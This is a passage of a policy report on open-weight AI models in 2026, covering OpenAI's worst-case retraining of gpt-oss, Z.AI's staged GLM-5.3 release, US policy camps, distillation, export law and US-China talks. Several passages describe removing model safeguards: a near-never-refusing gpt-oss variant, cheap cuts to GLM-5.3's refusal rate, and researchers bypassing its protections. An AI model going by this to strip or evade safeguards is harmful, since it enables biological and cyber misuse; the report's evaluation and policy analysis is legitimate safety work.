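A developer that can't make its safeguards last can still find out how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach its "High" danger level in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

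Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI played the role of a skilled team of attackers that could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first produced a version of the model that almost never refused requests and kept its general abilities. They then used OpenAI's best training methods to make the model as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking.

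The retraining helped substantially in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing. The retrained model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of the company's four tests and did worse on the other three. It scored about the same as o3 on further tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio. The retraining made little difference in hacking. Neither o3 nor any version of the model could break into the practice networks without hints. The retrained model usually failed for general reasons, such as using time poorly or giving up too soon, rather than because it lacked security knowledge.

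OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group confirmed that the retrained model stayed below the High level, which contributed to the decision to publish. OpenAI had assumed from the start that its safeguards would fail, so it based the release on the model's limited abilities.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training material was limited, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model. They also note that they did not retrain the rival open models they used for comparison, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added in biology. They warn that even small open models may reach the High level if progress continues.

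Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI judged its own model by its own rules, without outside oversight, and partly by comparing it with other models that keep improving. OpenAI did get comments from outside groups, including METR and SecureBio, but none of them had a say in the decision. Özcan and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. OpenAI's approach is still the best published example of how to test an open-weight model before release, but the reassuring result applies only to gpt-oss, which was much weaker at hacking than the open models of late 2026.

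### Two weeks with GLM-5.3

Casper and colleagues recommend staged release because it lets a developer watch for unexpected uses and change its safeguards, or its plans, before it releases the weights.

Z.AI tried this with GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August 2026. The company planned to spend about two weeks strengthening its controls while its security partners tested the model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that it also opened a website listing more than 2,400 software flaws that its GLM models had found, over 1,000 of them serious or critical, and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

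ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.AI screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The first two protections apply only to the service that Z.AI itself runs.

GLM-5.3's weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that the licence requires a security review only if an organisation has annual revenue above $10 billion and wants to offer the model as a service. The requirement therefore applies to only a few very large companies, none of them a likely attacker.

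Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying weights, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Concordia wrote its risk framework with Z.AI, so it isn't neutral, but the delay still seems to have been a real change in practice.

It is much less clear what the two weeks achieved. The model card lists many coding and hacking scores but no results from the safety evaluation, so outsiders can't tell what the partners found or whether Z.AI changed the model in response. A month after the release, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found the remaining safeguards easy to get around. Vetted partners are good at finding faults in a model, but they don't behave like criminals, so Z.AI would need a longer period of monitored public use to learn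 how people might abuse the model.

The delay may have helped defenders more. Anthropic had earlier given Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with similar hacking skills, to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. That head start lasted months, and two weeks is little time for organisations that are slow to install fixes.

The model's size may also have slowed its spread among attackers. KIberblick says running it takes at least 217 gigabytes, too much for an ordinary laptop. Even so, the model's page later showed about 410,000 downloads in one month. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had seen no serious attack publicly attributed to the model by 6 October and took this as a reason not to ban open models. The next day, CrowdStrike named GLM-5.3 among the tools used in the South Korean bank breaches. Neither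 observation is enough to establish how dangerous the release was.

### What public money could add

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in five areas. They leave policy aside, so the last column of this table shows what a public body could provide to help with these problems.

| Area | What researchers still need to learn | What a public body could provide |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which dangers filtering removes, and whether it works in large models and many languages | Computing power to train filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model |
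| Training against tampering | How to make harmful retraining expensive enough to deter people | Secure facilities for tests with truly dangerous material |
| Tests of tampering | How dangerous a model becomes after someone deliberately retrains it | Shared test sets and independent testers |
| Staged release | What developers can learn from partial access before they publish | A confidential way to pool lessons from several companies |
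| Tracing released models | Where copies go, how people alter them and what they use them for | Long-term monitoring |

Money matters most for the first row. The clearest way to judge a filter is to train two models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered, and a developer may discover only at the end of a long run that the filter failed. Companies have little reason to pay for a second, deliberately worse model. O'Brien and colleagues made this comparison using models with 6.9 billion weights. Repeating it with models ten times larger would show whether filtering still works when a model is better at inferring information missing from its training data.

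Shared test sets would make results comparable. OpenAI and EleutherAI reached different conclusions about filtering, but they used different models and filters and mostly different questions, so it is unclear which difference mattered. A public body could keep a common set of questions private so that developers couldn't train on the answers. It could also ask every participating company to state what it had filtered and how much.

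Secure facilities would allow research that can't be done openly. O'Brien and colleagues worked only with harmless substitutes for dangerous biology, so they could not find out how much effort it would take to collect truly dangerous material or how much a model would learn from it. As a precaution, they also did not publish the documents they had filtered out. Scientists with security clearance could study both questions on an isolated computer. The same facility could hold deliberately retrained models, such as those OpenAI made for its own study and did not release, and let outside testers check a developer's worst-case claims.

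Even a proven method will protect people only if the developers of the strongest open models use it. Filtering takes little compute, but a company may not want to sell a model with less knowledge than its rival's. Most of the leading open-model developers are Chinese, and a filter that works on English text may miss the same information in Chinese. EleutherAI and AISI published their code and models, so developers in any country can test the method on their own data.

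## What do the opposing camps want governments to do?

Three camps dominated the American debate in 2026, and none asked for a ban on open-weight models. More than 200 technology companies want the government to support open models and act against demonstrated harms. Anthropic wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to be tested for safety before release. Two Republican House committee chairmen want the country to rely less on Chinese models and build American open ones. The camps disagree about which danger is worse, who should have to prove their case, and how much American rules can do about Chinese models.

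### The technology companies: keep weights open

In July 2026, some Trump administration officials suggested they would soon restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged copying of American ones, according to Tech Policy Press. Companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) puts the number of signers at 235. They include Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, which signed late.

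The signers' main argument is that open weights let more organizations build with AI. A start-up or a university can adapt an advanced model without training its own or paying top prices for every task. It can also keep its data on its own machines and change suppliers without losing what it has built. The signers expect the resulting competition to lower the price of chips, cloud computing and applications as well as models.

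The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and altered copies are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models can also fail, sometimes in ways outsiders can't detect, and that an economy that relies on a few of them is vulnerable if any one fails. They add that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of similar ability. Several large security companies signed, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which makes that last claim somewhat more credible.

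The signers ask for computing power for start-ups and researchers, and for public investment in shared datasets, tools and ways of evaluating models. They also ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" that would stifle competition or push the work overseas, but they do not explain when a restriction would stop being premature. Companies were still lobbying in December, when the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

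### Anthropic: test every sufficiently capable model

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply three days later, saying that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good. He also separated two fears that he thinks the debate confuses.

Amodei's greater fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build better AI than the United States and use it to gain lasting military superiority or to repress its own people. Open weights hardly matter to this fear, because the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security services.

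His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will behave in ways nobody intended. He thinks open weights may raise this risk. But he opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese models, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning such attacks.

He proposes three measures. The first is to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling, since China can make only a limited number of its own chips. The second is to act against industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on huge numbers of answers from another company's model. The third is to require testing for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

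Amodei does not set the threshold for "sufficiently capable" or say what should happen to a model that fails. Anthropic had partly addressed what should happen to such a model in June, when it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

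An advantage of this proposal is that nobody needs to decide beforehand whether open models are more dangerous. But identical rules would not affect open and closed models equally. A closed model with a dangerous ability might pass because its developer filters requests and watches for abuse, while an open model with the same ability would probably fail because a competent tester would assume that someone will remove its safeguards. Supporters of openness can fairly object that the rules would mostly hold back open models. Anthropic could reply that open models would fail more often because releasing them carries more risk.

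### The House chairmen: depend less on China

On 20 November 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a report by their chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar. They had opened the inquiry in April. According to the Select Committee's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees examined both security and whether American policy leaves companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

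The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They also received classified briefings, consulted security executives and developers of leading models, and held closed-door roundtables with federal agencies, industry representatives and academics. Closed roundtables let companies admit which models they use without alarming their customers, but leave no public record of who objected to what. The report has a classified annex, so outsiders can check the company case studies more easily than the claims about Chinese intentions.

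The chairmen make five findings. Chinese open models are already common in the American economy, and much of their use is hard to track. Companies choose them because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models, and no American open model matches that combination. Much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. Beijing promotes open weights to make other countries dependent. The security risks are growing as the models improve.

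The case studies support the first two findings well. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and one of these versions handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Anysphere built its main model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot, and the public learned of this only when an independent developer recognised it. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything, so sales figures would not have shown that they used Chinese models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that, according to the committees, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over a year on the leading site that distributes open models.

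The chairmen compare this with Huawei and ZTE, Chinese companies whose telecom equipment spread through rural America because it was affordable and worked. The House intelligence committee warned about the equipment in 2012, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think AI could be worse, because people can rename a model and build it into other products, whereas a radio stays where it was installed.

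The chairmen's own evidence suggests that replacing a model is often easier than replacing a radio. DoorDash told them that it had 25 families of Chinese models in substantial use. One model was part of a larger system and could take up to six months to replace, but the company could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Beijing also can't switch off a copy that runs on an American server. It could withhold future versions or change their licences, and the chairmen note that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. That gives China some leverage over companies that need to stay up to date, though less than the comparison with Huawei implies.

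The danger of hidden faults is harder to dismiss. The committees cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that widespread use of Chinese AI spreads such weaknesses "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". The committees acknowledge that running the model in the United States keeps a company's data from being sent to China, but this does not make the model's code more secure. The committees also found that a Chinese military tender in July required the use of DeepSeek. This is weak evidence against American use of the model, since any army can download an open model.

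*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) outlines the report's 12 recommendations. The chairmen want an American open-weight initiative, a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. They want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically and keep them out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want American developers of open models to get federal computing power and have government agencies as customers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

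| | Technology companies | Anthropic | House chairmen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Shared evaluation tools, no early restrictions | Mandatory before release for all sufficiently capable models | Systematic evaluation of Chinese models |
| Chinese open models | No separate policy | No ban on business use | Out of federal systems and high-risk infrastructure |
| American open models | Computing power for start-ups and researchers | The same tests as closed models | Federal computing power and government customers |
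| Distillation | Act on unlawful extraction, protect the technique | Crack down on industrial-scale operations | Impose costs on illicit extraction |

The government had started moving toward the chairmen's position before they published. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In October the Department of Homeland Security ordered all federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's technology from their IT systems, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). In November, according to Reuters, the administration was considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese models. That would discourage the practice without a ban that could anger industry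 or Beijing.

### The quarrel over distillation

Distillation is a standard way to make a smaller, cheaper version of a large model. The dispute is about a practice MeriTalk describes, in which people query someone else's closed model tens of thousands of times to imitate it. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have all reported such campaigns against their models, which violated the companies' terms of service, according to the America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI jointly warned that six leading Chinese developers had run these campaigns on an industrial scale, probably with their government's knowledge. The House chairmen write that the developers used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to hide who was sending the queries.

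The July letter defends distillation as part of a long tradition of learning from existing technology, which Willison called the letter's one surprising note. But it also treats "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" as a legitimate concern and calls for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to deal with them, a remedy Amodei also endorses. Going by their stated positions, the signers and Amodei would both accept a law against using false accounts to copy a model, and neither wants to outlaw distillation itself.

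They would still have to agree on when copying becomes unlawful and how severely to punish it. One House bill would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian entities that use improper methods and to consider sanctions against them, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). Defining "improper" by the number of questions asked could catch researchers who test a model thoroughly. False identities and attempts to evade a block are better evidence of bad faith.

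Critics also question the accusers. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports their complaint that Anthropic is poorly placed to make the accusation because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over pirated books. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily in turn used an editorial headline to accuse Washington of distilling Chinese models (China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026)). Both replies allege hypocrisy, but neither shows that the copying didn't happen.

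Distillation matters for open weights because it may shorten the capability lag. Amodei argues that distillation takes far less computing power than training from scratch and can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the best American models, though not past them. If he is right, stopping distillation would lengthen the lag and give defenders more time.

The chairmen's stronger claim, that much of China's apparent progress depends on extraction, is harder to confirm. Z.AI says GLM-5.3 learned to hack by practicing finding flaws. Some American knowledge also reaches China through ordinary trade. The committees cite a Forbes report that American companies earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese laboratories. A crackdown on fraudulent accounts would not stop either the practice or the sales.

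### Who would profit

Most of the companies in this argument would make money from the policy they recommend. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips to people who run models, and Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave rent out computers, so all of them gain when good models are free. DoorDash, one of the committees' three examples, signed the July letter and saves money by using open models. Axios reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the campaign for the letter. Nvidia would lose potential sales under Amodei's chip policy.

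Google's and OpenAI's support for the letter is harder to explain, since both depend on closed models. About a week before the letter, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had called open weights "inherently decelerationist", arguing that they discourage investment in the most advanced models. The International Center for Law & Economics published a rebuttal arguing that he misunderstood how markets create value. OpenAI then signed the letter, which is much closer to the rebuttal than to Ball's view. It had little to lose by signing, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing anything, and refusing would have exposed it to the criticism Anthropic received.

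Anthropic has an obvious interest in weaker Chinese competition. Nearly free Chinese models cut into the revenue that American developers need to pay for data centres and staff, according to a Bloomberg story in The Edge Singapore. Each of Amodei's three measures could slow the development of those models or make it more expensive. But he rejects the ban on business use that would protect Anthropic's sales most directly, and his testing rule would apply to Anthropic's own models.

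The House chairmen have no products to sell, but federal computing power and government contracts would subsidise American developers of open models. The committees also took advice from companies with a stake in the outcome. Some of their evidence on GLM-5.3's hacking ability came from an "American frontier AI developer", apparently Anthropic, although NIST separately found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open model for hacking.

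### A few closed providers or a release that nobody can undo

All three camps fear concentrated power. The technology companies worry that a few AI providers will hold too much of it, Amodei worries about authoritarian governments, and the chairmen worry about Beijing's influence over American business.

The technology companies had a recent example when they wrote their letter. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone for nearly three weeks. Businesses that had built products on Fable 5 had no say in the decision and no copy of the model to run themselves, while a business using downloaded weights would have been unaffected.

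The same episode also supports the case for closed models. Officials believed people could bypass the safeguards on a model with dangerous hacking capabilities, and within hours nobody could use the model. If Anthropic had published the weights, the government could not have done anything comparable. Whether the shutdown was an abuse or a useful precaution depends on how serious the flaw was, which Anthropic and the White House disputed.

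Market concentration is easier to reverse than the release of a model. A government can enforce competition law, pay for computing power or require companies to let customers move their data, and new competitors may appear without government help. None of this would recover a published model. But a company far ahead of its rivals might use its lead to gain political influence or improve its next model faster, so governments can't count on reversing concentration later.

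Open weights also spread power less widely than the letter implies. Few organisations can run a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro on their own machines, and the rest must rent computers from a cloud company. Some of the power therefore moves from companies that own models to companies that own data centres, several of which signed the letter. Users may also come to depend on a few open-weight developers for new versions. Even so, a customer who can move a model between cloud companies is in a stronger position than a customer of a single closed provider.

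The conflict is greatest over the few most capable models. A company that wants to summarise support calls doesn't need the best hacking model, and slightly older open models already keep prices down. Holding back a dangerous model for six months would therefore do little harm to ordinary competition. Anthropic's exemption for less capable models fits this compromise. The compromise would not satisfy someone who thinks that exclusive control of the most capable models, even for a few months, makes a company too powerful.

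### Who has to prove their case

The letter's signers want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and object to assuming that closed systems are safer. Under their approach, developers may publish models until someone shows a good reason for a restriction. Amodei would require developers of very capable models to go through testing before publishing them. Tech Policy Press takes a similar view. It calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that this doesn't justify exempting them from duties to reduce risk. The White House's reported exemption of American open models from government review is closer to what the signers want.

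The House chairmen would base the burden on where a model comes from. Even if a Chinese model performed well in tests, an agency would need a narrow waiver to use it in federal systems. This makes sense for a buyer worried about hidden faults, which tests may miss, but less sense as protection against misuse, because an American model with the same hacking ability would be just as useful to a criminal.

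Much depends on what counts as proof of harm. According to Bot Mutiny, the committees report that someone could cut the refusal rate of Z.AI's latest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. This shows that the safeguards are cheap to remove, but not that anyone has been harmed. The South Korean bank breaches did harm people, but it is unclear whether the published weights made a difference. A government that required proof of both the harm and the weights' role in it would not yet have acted.

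Demanding proof of safety has the opposite problem: a strict enough rule could keep almost any strong model from being released, because testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one. A workable rule would probably let developers publish models freely below a stated level of ability and require them to show, above that level, that the release adds little danger. The signers could accept such a rule if they treat a laboratory result as a demonstrated harm, and Amodei's proposal already works this way. The two sides would then argue about where to set the level, which neither has specified.

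### What export law can and cannot reach

The June directive was the government's first attempt to use export law to control access to an AI model rather than its weights. Commerce told Anthropic it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Commerce reportedly acted after another American company raised concerns that researchers had found a way around the safeguards (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models worldwide late that Friday (Kahn, 2026).

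Two weeks later, the Commerce Department allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. Reddie (2026) quotes the commerce secretary's finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these partners. The department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

The legal basis was doubtful. Commerce relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet its order covered every foreigner. It also had to treat using a model as an export, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why that is hard to justify. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it, but only if someone releases the technology. A person who types a question into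 Fable 5 receives an answer and never sees the weights or the code.

Commerce had previously taken the same view. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department held that using software over the internet is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought the department lacked it.

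Commerce's best argument may be distillation. If foreigners can copy a model's abilities by questioning it, access could amount to a release of the technology. The Harvard essay counters that engineers can sometimes recover source code from a finished program, yet the regulations don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. A customer with employees in Canada challenged the directive in court on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew it a week later, so the courts may never decide the question.

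Export law applies more easily to a model's weights than to access to the model, because the weights are the technology itself. But according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the regulations exempt software that is already widely available, and the Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 covered the weights of some closed models but excluded published weights. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025.

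| What the government might want to control | Does US export law reach it? |
|---|---|
| Advanced chips sold to China | Yes, though smugglers evade the controls |
| Unpublished weights of an American model, sent abroad | Probably |
| Foreigners' use of an American model over the internet | Disputed |
| Weights that an American developer has already published | Probably not |
| Chinese weights that Americans download | No, because nothing leaves the United States |

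*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that the controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the clearest chokepoint, because they are physical objects that a small number of companies make. Weights that are still on a developer's own servers are another. Once the developer publishes the weights, it loses control of them, and export law can do almost nothing to restrict them.

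To keep Chinese weights out, the government would need a law covering imports or use. The Harvard essay mentions an emergency order on foreign communications technology entering the country, which fits better, but the statute behind it protects "informational materials", and a court would have to decide whether a file of weights qualifies. The chairmen's proposal for federal systems avoids most of this difficulty, because a government can choose what it buys.

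### Do rules at home keep models from attackers?

The camps agree more on this question than their rhetoric suggests. Amodei thinks a ban on business use would not stop attackers. The House chairmen recommend keeping Chinese models out of sensitive American systems. This could protect those systems from faults in the models, but it would not stop a criminal in another country from downloading the models. To deal with attackers, the chairmen separately recommend that agencies and companies share information about threats and strengthen their defences.

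Restricting American open models would also do little at present, because the strongest open models are Chinese. One Just Security contributor argues that shutting down American open-weight development would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models without slowing China. Another adds that export controls would force developers to check every user's identity, which would end open access while doing little about misuse in the United States.

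This argument depends on which country is ahead. If an American company published a model that was much better at hacking than any Chinese model, attackers everywhere would gain an ability they could not have found elsewhere for months. A rule that applied only to American companies would then matter a great deal. The chairmen's American initiative makes this situation more likely because it is meant to produce open models good enough to win customers from Chinese ones. The chairmen already want the government to evaluate Chinese models, and they would need a policy for testing the new American ones too.

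Anthropic's testing rule has the same gap if only the United States adopts it, because it would not have applied to GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amodei writes that testing would have to be global and include China. Until then, he relies on indirect measures, chip controls and action against distillation, to slow the training of models beyond the reach of American law. Chip controls were already in place when the Chinese models of 2026 appeared. Those models might have been stronger without the controls, so the policy hasn't necessarily failed, but their release shows that it can't replace defences against models already in circulation.

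A government could also press American websites to remove dangerous Chinese models. That would deter only casual misusers, and it would annoy researchers and security teams who download the models for legitimate work.

### What all three could accept governments convening

The camps could most easily work together on how to test models. The signers want public investment in evaluation tools, Amodei wants rigorous tests before release, and the chairmen want regular evaluation of Chinese models. CAISI could bring together open-weight developers, closed-model companies, security agencies and academics to agree on methods, including how hard testers should try to remove a model's safeguards. It could then apply those methods to every strong open model, from any country, within days of release. British and American testers have already tested Kimi K3 that quickly.

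Security companies, AI companies and agencies could also share what they know about attacks, which should be acceptable to everyone. This would help defenders whatever the government decides about open weights, and it would begin to supply the evidence of real harm that the signers ask for.

Tracing where models come from is more sensitive. The signers admit that altered copies are hard to trace, and the chairmen want buyers to know what is inside a product. Engineers from both sides could develop a common format for recording which earlier models a model was built from. Companies such as DoorDash might cooperate on a voluntary standard but resist one that the government used to shame them for choosing Chinese models.

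A fourth group could draft a legal definition that separates ordinary distillation from fraud. Closed-model companies would need to show which patterns they treat as evidence of copying, and open-model developers and independent researchers would need to explain which of those patterns also occur in honest work. The companies would best share their patterns confidentially, because published detection methods are easy to evade. The proposed definition should be open to public comment, since it would bind people outside the group.

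The chairmen's roundtables included agencies, industry and academics, but were held in private. A body would be more likely to persuade all three camps if it published its membership, methods and dissenting opinions, and kept only intelligence and trade secrets confidential. It should also agree on its tests before examining a particular model, because once a result threatens a planned release, Anthropic will want it to count as grounds for delay, and many of the letter's signers will ask whether it shows any real harm.

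## Can rival governments work together on this?

Rival governments could probably share ways of testing models, but they are unlikely to agree soon on limits on what companies may publish. By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents. Their public statements did not mention open weights.

No country can deal with the problem alone, because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and people anywhere can download them. Hall (2026) reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that seven of the ten most-used models in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers was unlikely to keep comparable models from malicious users elsewhere. China's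 government can likewise regulate Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Z.AI, but it cannot stop someone abroad from using their models, or an American one, against a Chinese bank.

### What Chinese officials and experts say

China's main official statement on AI dangers is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national cybersecurity standards committee first issued in 2024. It is guidance, not law. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that the framework lists misuse in the nuclear, biological and chemical fields. The framework also warns that flaws in a base model can pass to models built on it. A 2025 revision added that open release can make it easier for criminals to train harmful versions. The framework does not tell developers to keep their weights private.

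Some Chinese experts propose a stricter measure than any the US government is known to ask of American open-weight developers. Under the risk framework that Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, a developer would suspend any release that crossed a fixed red line. But the framework is voluntary, and only one of China's leading developers helped write it.

Open release is also a commercial and diplomatic strategy for China. MacCarthy and Schonander write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) that Chinese developers chose it to embed their models widely at home and abroad. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Chinese officials therefore have a strong reason to prefer safeguards that let releases continue.

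New export rules could give them more control over those releases. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that on 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models and agents. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

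The exemption protects what Chinese companies have already published, which cannot be recalled. How the rules treat new releases is less clear. Simplified licensing suggests that a company might still need permission before it uploads the weights of a restricted model, and officials could require a safety test before granting it. If so, China would have a legal power over open weights that the US government has said its own testing scheme does not create. But Chinese officials might use that power mainly to protect valuable technology.

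Until a final list takes effect, companies must register in advance any exports of technologies on the draft list, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The draft has not stopped large releases so far. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro within weeks of the draft's publication.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the talks did not continue under the next American administration.

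Accounts differ on why Geneva achieved so little. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Asia Society argues that both sides lacked people with technical knowledge of the leading models and authority over them. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington treated them as a security matter.

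Trump and Xi agreed to revive the talks in May 2026 and met at the White House on 24 September. Before the meeting, Trump played down the prospect of new rules, saying he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But Xi called for safeguards at the summit, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

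The summit produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither announcement mentions open weights in its lines on AI, nor does *Urgent* (2026), the report on the outcome by China's state news agency, Xinhua. The leaders may have discussed open weights in private.

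The announcements also left out how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. Nearly two months later, the governments still had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

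An incident channel works better for closed models than for open ones. A company that runs its own model may notice when the model breaks out of a test, and can tell its government. When someone uses a downloaded copy in an attack, the first person to notice may be a victim in a third country. For open weights, the most useful warning would come before publication, when a developer's tests reveal a dangerous new ability. The two governments have not publicly committed to giving each other such warnings.

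Later statements came a little closer to this. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent was more specific, saying they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview he called Chinese models "dangerous" and said attackers were using them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It is unclear whether the new dialogue's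 planned November round took place. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### The network of AI institutes

Governments that trust one another more than rivals do already test models together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in November 2024. Its first members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. MacCarthy and Schonander describe its mission as sharing research on AI risks and developing good ways to test advanced systems. The mission covers both open and closed models and sets no policy on when a developer should publish weights.

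Open weights make joint testing easier because each team can examine the same model without asking a company for special access. Before the network's launch, American, British and Singaporean testers tried out a common set of tests on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta.

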